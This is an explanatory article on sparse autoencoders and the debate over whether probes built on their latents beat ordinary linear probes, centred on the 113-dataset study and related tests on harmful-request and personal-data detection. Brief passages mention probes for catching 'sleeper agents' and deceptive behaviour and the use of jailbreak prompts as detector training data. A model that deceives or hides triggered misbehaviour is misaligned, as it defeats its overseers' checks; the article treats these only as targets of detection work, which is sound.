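# Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? The Sparse Probing Study and the Debate It Fed

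## What sparse autoencoders and probes are, and why one was used to test the other

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those numbers into parts a person can read. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) called SAEs and their close relatives the field's most popular way of breaking a model into parts without labelled data. It was less clear whether those parts were useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on a practical task, classifying text, by comparing SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets. Most of the argument about that test depends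 on how SAEs and ordinary classifiers work.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the small research model Pythia-70M and several thousand in larger models. These vectors must contain any information the model has extracted from the text so far, such as that it is in French or that the writer is angry.

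Noting which texts raise the value of a single entry, or neuron, mostly fails to show what that neuron represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of text polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. This is normally true of ordinary text, since a passage about court procedure, for example, is seldom also about Korean grammar.

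Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues consider a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on text prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts.

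### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition account is right, each activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a large stock, and the task is to recover the stock from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this with two layers, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer vector $z$. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It scales each direction by the value of its latent and adds them up, which gives $\hat{x}$, a rebuilt version of the original activation. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

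$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents by summing the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a further constraint, shrinking all the latents and lengthening the decoder's directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of the directions. Training uses no labels, so nobody has to specify beforehand which concepts to look for.

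The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. At a given width, a lower L0 generally means a worse reconstruction.

The penalty in the formula turns off latents that should be off, but it also lowers the values of latents that should be on. Two later variants avoid this. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises L0 directly.

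Researchers quickly moved from applying SAEs to toy models to applying them to commercial ones. Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE work in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published theirs in October. The Anthropic team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script in the same way.

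In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and about 65% of the latents in the widest SAE were never active over ten million tokens. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text.

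Training SAEs at this scale is expensive, and outside researchers mostly depend on published ones. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Google later released GemmaScope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

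### Putting names to latents

After training, a latent is a number with no label. People can usually find a label by reading the texts that activate the latent, but they can't do this for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model. This is called automated interpretation, or autointerp. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads samples of text on which the latent is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on new text. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

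The early scores were uneven. Among the descriptions of the first five latents in one of their SAEs, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. On average, latents in the earlier layers scored well above neurons and directions from older statistical methods, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

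Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing latents from published SAEs, including Gemma Scope's. It shows the latents with descriptions and the texts that activate them.

A good autointerp score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring hardly penalized descriptions that were too broad. The result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is more awkward, because Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still got latents that looked interpretable. A random network has learned nothing, so some of that apparent interpretability must come from the text or from the SAE itself.

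### Linear probes and how to score them

A probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks a concept, collects texts with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to see what each layer of a network makes easy to read off. The standard form is logistic regression:

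$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, often that of the text's last token, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The vector $w$ has one weight for each entry of $x$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. This is a dense probe because it uses every entry of the raw activation. It shows that the activation contains the information in linear form, but not that the model uses it, a limitation Sharkey and colleagues stress.

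An SAE probe has the same form but takes latents as its input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Each latent's average value is computed on the positive texts and on the negative texts, and the classifier is fitted on only the *k* latents with the largest gap between the two. With *k* = 1, the probe is a single latent and a cut-off, and its accuracy measures how closely that latent matches the concept.

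Kantamneni and colleagues compare probes by their AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two positive texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The positive text scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off chosen for calling a text positive. In this example it is 50% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 75% with a cut-off of 0.3.

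### No answer key

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE against one, a problem they have known about from the start. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a metric for whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several rough signals, including reading the latents. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy but said they had little confidence that it was the best one.

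Most later work reported how well an SAE rebuilds activations at a given L0. That is easy to measure and improve, but an SAE can score well on it without being useful. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. The mismatch also occurs in real SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of them and found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse than its rivals on the standard measures but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

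Newer scores have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores from the SAEBench suite. Two of them switch off chosen latents and measure the effect on a classifier. When 500 latents were switched off, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable score in the audit came from a probing test that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that score could not reliably distinguish versions of the same design.

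With no answer key for checking whether the latents are the true ones, the researchers tested whether SAEs are useful instead. If SAEs expose a model's concepts, they argued, SAEs should help with a practical task that is hard to fake, and should beat the simpler methods people already use for it. Probing suited this test because its labels give the correct answers, and the competing method performs well and takes little compute. Probes also have practical uses, and researchers have used them to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

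### Why SAE probes might win, and why they might not

The case for SAE probes rests on inductive bias, the assumptions built into a method before it is fitted to data. A dense probe has few such assumptions. Given 20 labelled texts and several thousand weights, it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones. A penalty on large weights helps, but many wrong solutions remain. An SAE probe with 16 latents has 16 weights and an intercept. If one of those latents already represents the concept, a handful of examples should be enough to find it, and a few wrong labels should do less damage. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected any benefit to appear where training data are scarce, unbalanced between the classes, partly mislabelled, or different in kind from the test data.

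Counting only its 16 weights slightly understates the SAE probe's risk of overfitting. Training the probe also involves picking those 16 latents from tens of thousands or more, using the same few examples, and with so many candidates some will separate 20 texts by luck.

The main objection, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) raise in *Position*, is that an SAE's reconstruction holds strictly less information about a token than the original activation does, so a classifier that uses the SAE has less information available. The loss can be large. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, even though the SAE scored 98.2% on the conventional measure of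 fidelity.

Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation itself, which suggests that SAEs leave out structure systematically. An SAE may have no latent for the concept a probe needs. For example, SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack a good latent for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one.

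The objection is serious, but SAEs could still help. A linear probe can use only linearly readable information, and the SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it could in principle expose something a dense probe would miss. More importantly, a probe trained on 20 examples is usually limited by the number of examples rather than the information in them. The dense probe should do better when clean labels are plentiful, but when labels are scarce or unreliable, a helpful bias from the SAE might outweigh the detail it loses. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested SAEs under these difficult conditions. They also concede that even a perfect set of the model's concepts might help a probe only mildly, so poor results would be stronger evidence against SAEs as an aid to classification than against their latents as a description of the model.

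## The comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues presented their study in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They ran most of it on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each of the 113 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy for a probe, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", while others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

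### How the probes worked

Every probe received one activation per text, the one at the last token, because by then the model has read the whole text. All activations came from layer 20, where ordinary probes scored best on average. For the SAE probes, the team used the usual selection rule, which ranks each latent $i$ by the gap between its class averages:

$$d_i = \left|\,m_i^{\text{yes}} - m_i^{\text{no}}\,\right|$$

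Here $m_i^{\text{yes}}$ is the latent's average value on the training texts for which the answer is yes, and $m_i^{\text{no}}$ is its average on the others. The team fitted a logistic regression to the $k$ latents with the largest $d_i$. They used $k = 16$ for probes a person could read and $k = 128$ for better performance.

The formula ranks latents by the size of the gap alone, without accounting for how much each latent varies within a class. In a made-up example, one latent is 0 on every "no" text and 1 on every "yes" text, so it separates the classes perfectly with a gap of 1. Another averages 27 on one class and 30 on the other but varies by 20 within both, so it separates them badly, yet it ranks higher because its gap is 3. The first latent would probably still be selected if there were 128 places, but not if there were only one. Researchers still use the rule, for example in *Activation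 Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

Gemma Scope offers many SAEs for layer 20, so Kantamneni and colleagues first tried them all. Width made almost no difference, while a higher L0 and a larger $k$ both helped. They kept the highest-L0 SAE at each of three widths (roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents). The best probes came from the least sparse SAEs, which was an early bad sign for the method.

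The competition was five methods trained on the raw activations:

- logistic regression, the standard dense probe;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activation to its main directions of variation;
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

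Each method had ten settings to choose from. Logistic regression, the simplest of them, most often came out best.

### The quiver of arrows

With this many probes and tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. To guard against this, the team measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available. They called this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with each method as an arrow. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. The gain is the second test AUC minus the first.

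The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works on one task.

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| PCA regression | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe, *k* = 16 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, *k* = 128 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.90 on the test. With them, the practitioner picks the SAE probe with 128 latents and gets 0.89, so adding SAE probes to the options lowers the score by 0.01. Someone who looked at the test column first would report that the 16-latent probe beat every baseline. That is true, but it doesn't help a practitioner who has to choose a probe before seeing the test scores.

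The team had run into this problem themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the paper, they say they were excited by SAE wins on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably predict whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

### Results under five conditions

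Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result when data was plentiful.

To test data scarcity, they trained probes at 20 sample sizes between 2 and 1,024. To test class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and used the same share in the test set. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any sample size or level of imbalance. The rule selected them on up to 40 datasets in a single setting, most often when there were very few examples or the classes were very lopsided, but they did no better on the test set than the methods they replaced.

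For label noise, the team flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. At 50%, the labels carry no information. The validation labels were corrupted too, so choosing a probe by the quiver rule would have been partly arbitrary. The team instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, the 128-latent probe on the narrowest SAE. The SAE probe won on many individual datasets but not on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased, contrary to the prediction based on inductive bias.

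The last condition was covariate shift, in which the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. The team used eight datasets with 300 shifted test examples each. Two came from an existing collection of grammar and entailment tasks designed to be hard. For three others, the team translated the text into another language, and for the remaining three they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. Validation data from the original distribution again don't reliably predict performance on the test texts, so the team also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, which generalised better overall.

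The team did not use the strongest available SAE in the shift test. They chose one with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. Gemma Scope also has an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193, and SAEs with higher L0 had done better in the team's own trial. The choice may have weakened the SAE probe a little, but probably not enough to explain failures as large as the one described below.

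The team repeated the standard, scarcity, imbalance and noise tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using a TopK SAE with 128,000 latents at layer 16. SAE probes again brought no improvement, although they had a clearer advantage on a few datasets than on any dataset with Gemma. The team did not repeat the shift test, so that result depends on one model and eight datasets.

### The "living room" latent

One of the shifted tasks is to detect the phrase "living room", first in English sentences and then in French translations. The SAE has a latent with the automatic description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Its AUC is 0.99 on the English text but 0.64 on the French text.

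Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The probe might be relying on latents that matched the label only by coincidence in the training data, or the right latent might fail on the new text. To test the first, they took the top eight latents for each of three shifted tasks, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then dropped the least relevant. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on an entailment task. These gains are small compared with the drop from English to French.

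The third task was to recognise politicians among historical figures, and the paper reports its result inconsistently. The main text states that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists the task as a case where pruning failed. The 0.077 change is almost certainly a decrease.

The rankings were not very reliable either. For the living-room task, the language model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.65. The team did not find out why.

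To test the second explanation, the team translated "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation in each. It was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The latent represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which a user could not have known from its description. The team had earlier found the same problem with a latent for "control group", which worked perfectly in English but was inactive in Spanish, German and French. They attributed this to Google having trained the SAEs on mostly English text.

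If that is right, better training could help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) added a masking step to SAE training. On two smaller models, this substantially raised the average AUC on the same eight shifted datasets, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

### How earlier positive results shrank

A few months before the paper, the same team posted preliminary results on about 60 of the datasets and recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to the toolkit. In those results, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on about 40% of datasets.

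Even at face value, 27% means that the baselines won or tied nearly three times out of four. Both the wins and the losses were largest when data were scarce. Such a method is useful only if one can tell beforehand which tasks it suits, and the quiver test showed that validation data did not reveal this. The team had also chosen its SAE after seeing which one won most often on the test data.

Other researchers had also reported gains. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, described experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling), rather than only its value at the last token. With this change, SAE probes matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations when the test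 prompts were synthetic, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected the baseline. Bricken's team had max-pooled the raw activations as well, taking the highest value of each entry across the prompt. This makes sense for latents, since a high value is supposed to mean that a concept is present. A single entry of a raw activation usually means nothing in particular, so its maximum is not very informative. A fairer opponent would also use the whole text, but in a way that suits raw activations. The team built one, an attention probe:

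$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ scores each token for the concept, as in an ordinary probe, and the vector $q$ determines how much each token's score counts. The probe learns both vectors from the labelled texts. Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying this kind of pooling.

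On a random selection of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE probes raised this to 19.6% when the baselines still used only the last token. When the team added attention probes and used validation AUC to choose between pooled and last-token versions on both sides, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages cannot come from 60 datasets, but they match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so some datasets may have dropped out of the count. Most of the apparent benefit of SAEs came from using the whole text, which a dense probe can also do, though a few SAE wins remained.

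One of the Anthropic results conflicts with the living-room case. When Bricken's team translated their synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into the base64 encoding, the SAE probe scored an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. They had trained that SAE on data heavy in biology text, so its latents may have covered the subject unusually well. The result comes from one dataset on one topic, but it shows that SAE latents do not always fail to generalize across languages.

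Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, made a stronger claim. They tested SAEs on jailbreak detection, harmful-prompt screening and toxicity in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, binarized the totals (1 if above 1, otherwise 0), and fitted a logistic regression to every latent rather than a selected few. The classifiers beat both baselines, a word-count method and a linear probe on the last token. Here too, the SAE classifiers used the whole text, while the only baseline built on the model's activations used one token.

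Kantamneni and colleagues tried binarization with the same threshold in their own pooled test, and it made SAE probes worse. This was not a full replication, because they pooled by maximum rather than by sum and kept 128 latents rather than all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reasonably concludes that the two sets of results need not conflict, since the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines, and it warns against attributing the whole difference to pooling. Gallifant's team did not show that their SAE classifiers would beat an attention probe.

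### Newer kinds of SAE

The team compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, to check whether the negative result applied only to older ones. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents each and were all trained on the same layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Designers had steadily improved how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but those improvements had hardly carried over to a practical task.

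The datasets have since become a standard test for new SAE designs, and a public software package, *sae-probes*, runs the standard, scarcity and imbalance conditions on any SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reported a new design that beat existing ones on SAEBench's sparse-probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tried. On the 113 datasets, the design improved on existing ones "only marginally".

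### Objections to the design

In the quiver test, most methods get a perfect validation score when there are only a few training examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues gave every such tie to an SAE probe. This rule selects SAE probes more often, which lowers the SAE side's average if they do worse on the test set than the baselines they replace. Giving ties to the baselines would have brought the difference closer to zero without producing a gain.

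Adding several SAE probes at once also creates more chances for one of them to score well on validation data by luck and then do worse on test data. The authors concede that this could count against SAEs. They answer that a practitioner would face the same risk, and that the best SAE probe also loses to the best baseline in a direct comparison without the quiver.

The researchers chose the SAEs and the values of $k$ partly based on test scores under standard conditions. They call this a slight leakage of test data and say they relied only on trends across many datasets. Any resulting bias would favour SAE probes, which still performed worse in the comparison.

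The choice of layer is harder to defend. Demian Till, commenting on the team's post, noted that they picked layer 20 because it was best for the baselines. If a model represents a concept cleanly at some other layer instead, a dense probe at layer 20 can still combine many weakly related signals, while an SAE probe limited to a few latents cannot. Till suggested adding each method at several layers to the quiver. One respondent under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called this a "fair point" but doubted that it would make much difference. The paper does not test it.

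Till also argued that even an ideal SAE, with a clean latent for every concept in the model, might do worse in this comparison. The model may have no single concept for what a dataset labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, or the concept may be a compound of more latents than $k$ allows. The study's data give this some support. On almost all the datasets, AUC kept rising, mostly smoothly, as $k$ grew, which is what one would expect if the information were spread over many latents. Till accepted that anyone planning to use SAEs for probing with scarce data should take the results seriously, but thought they were less informative about uses in which nobody knows in advance what to look for.

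The authors' conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They call the study a single data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs, and they still saw promise in using latents to spot flaws in datasets. They accept that more work might put SAE probes ahead of the baselines, provided that researchers put equal effort into both. They also suggest repeating the test on small models trained to play board games. Researchers know what such a model has to keep track of, so they could check whether even a probe built on the true features would beat a dense one.

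## Other tests: single tasks, a deployed system and synthetic data

An average over 113 datasets can hide a task that suits SAE probes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detection of prompts that ask for help with something harmful, a task they chose for its practical importance. Their experiment is not fully independent of the 113-dataset study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both and both use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, although the DeepMind experiment uses the chat version.

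### Detecting harmful requests

The team wanted a probe that works out of distribution (OOD), meaning on test data that differ systematically from the training data. They expected a probe built on a few latents to detect concepts such as danger or violence and ignore accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some harmful prompts and kept the label "harmful" whether or not the model complied. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set used other prompt collections, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings absent from the training set. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850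 OOD examples.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD set. A single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect in distribution, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The dense probe's OOD score was so high that an SAE probe could not have done meaningfully better, but it also shows that the dense probe did not have the poor generalization that SAEs were supposed to fix.

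The team suspected that their SAEs were a poor match for the task. Google had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone or resetting some latents to make room for new concepts did about as well as fine-tuning.

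Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation to see whether the SAE was discarding useful information. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the OOD set, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. This probe did not depend on selecting latents, so poor selection cannot be the only problem. The reconstruction kept enough information to sort familiar prompts but lost some that was useful for sorting unfamiliar ones.

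The team offered four candidate explanations for the weak OOD results:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it.
- The underlying concepts may be simple, but the SAE's latents match them poorly.
- The SAE may have no latents at all for some of the concepts.
- The SAE may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the relevant ones, which leaves a sparse probe no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

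The team guessed that several of these explanations apply at once. Better training might fix poorly matched or missing latents, but if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, the problem lies with SAEs as a method. The reconstruction result best fits missing latents but doesn't rule out the other explanations. Misleading patterns are less likely to be the main cause, because the team had already used SAE latents to find and remove several from the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

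Smith and colleagues also cite an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Finding personal data in real messages

The main result in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agent before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the filter the two companies built. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

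The filter runs a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, alongside the agent. A classifier reads the model's activations at layer 12 and labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The team couldn't train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they had a language model write training messages in English and Japanese, and tested the classifiers on real ones. Failing to detect personal data was the most serious error, so they mainly compared recall, the share of personal data that a classifier finds.

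On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the dense probes and the attention probes. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe when a classifier had to find the exact boundaries of each item and did better when finding half of an item's tokens was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still more convenient because a company can add new ones at almost no cost to a model it already runs, but this applies to dense probes too.

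Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes outperformed dense probes and suggested several reasons, including that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAE probes also did better on synthetic messages similar to the training data, both in Japanese and in the mixed-language set.

Another suggestion is that the SAE was small, with 8 latents for each entry of the activation, while earlier work mostly used 32. Goodfire expects larger SAEs to split concepts into narrower latents that generalise less well. The evidence for this is weak. In the 113-dataset study, width made almost no difference, even though the narrowest SAE had fewer than 5 latents per entry. Goodfire's Japanese-only SAE had 32 per entry and the probe using it still won, although that SAE also differed in design and came from another version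 of the model.

The use of Japanese is a better-supported explanation. On English-only synthetic messages, the SAE probe did not beat the dense one. Llama-3.1-8B does not officially support Japanese, and Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese text, whereas the SAE whose "living room" latent failed in French was trained mostly on English. Language does not explain everything, though. When Goodfire mislabelled some of the training data, SAE probes generally did better than dense probes even in English, contrary to the noise results on the 113 datasets. The noise was of a different kind, however, because Goodfire only swapped one type of personal data for another, for example labelling a name as an address, and left ordinary tokens correctly labelled.

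Goodfire also points out that its classifiers label individual tokens, while earlier studies classified whole texts. This might explain why the attention probes did poorly, since their main advantage is finding the informative tokens in a long text.

The choice of classifier may also matter. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and kept the best for each type of input: a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the dense probe. Both methods use decision trees, which split the data on one variable at a time. That suits latents, which are supposed to have individual meanings, better than the entries of a raw activation. An attention probe trained on SAE latents also lost to the random forest, so the latents alone don't explain the SAE probe's win. Most of the tests with mislabelled data used random forests for both SAE and dense probes, which may have hurt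 the dense probes' performance.

Goodfire's result shows that an SAE probe can be the best probe for a real system, but the comparison changes too many things at once to show why. It also doesn't show that SAE probes generally transfer better from synthetic to real text. In Anthropic's earlier experiments on biological weapons, SAE probes did slightly worse than dense ones on prompts written by people.

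### Tests with known answers

When an SAE probe fails on a real model, the fault may lie with the SAE, or the model may not have the concept in a simple form. Researchers can separate the two by generating artificial activations from features they choose themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did this with 16,384 features:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i + b$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space. Its strength $c_i$ is usually zero, and about 34 features are active at a time. The term $b$ is a constant offset. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one is present, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

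The SAEs had 4,096 latents, one for every four features, because researchers believe real SAEs also have too few latents to represent all of a model's concepts. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and measures that detector's F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of detections that are correct). The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the raw activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

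Till objected that a dataset's label may not correspond to any single concept in the model. Here every label does correspond to a single feature with its own direction, and the SAEs still did worse than dense probes. The size of the gap is less informative because the comparison is uneven. The dense probe learned from labels and used all 768 entries of the activation, while the SAE learned without labels and each latent was used alone. An SAE probe that combined 16 or 128 latents might do better.

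Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails under such favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real model, but one that passes might still fail there. They also don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the features more crowded, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions, but gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, mainly by finding the most frequent features. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none,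 so the failure depends heavily on the design.

These percentages don't predict how well SAE probes will do. A probe for a common concept could work even if the SAE had missed thousands of rare ones. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts.
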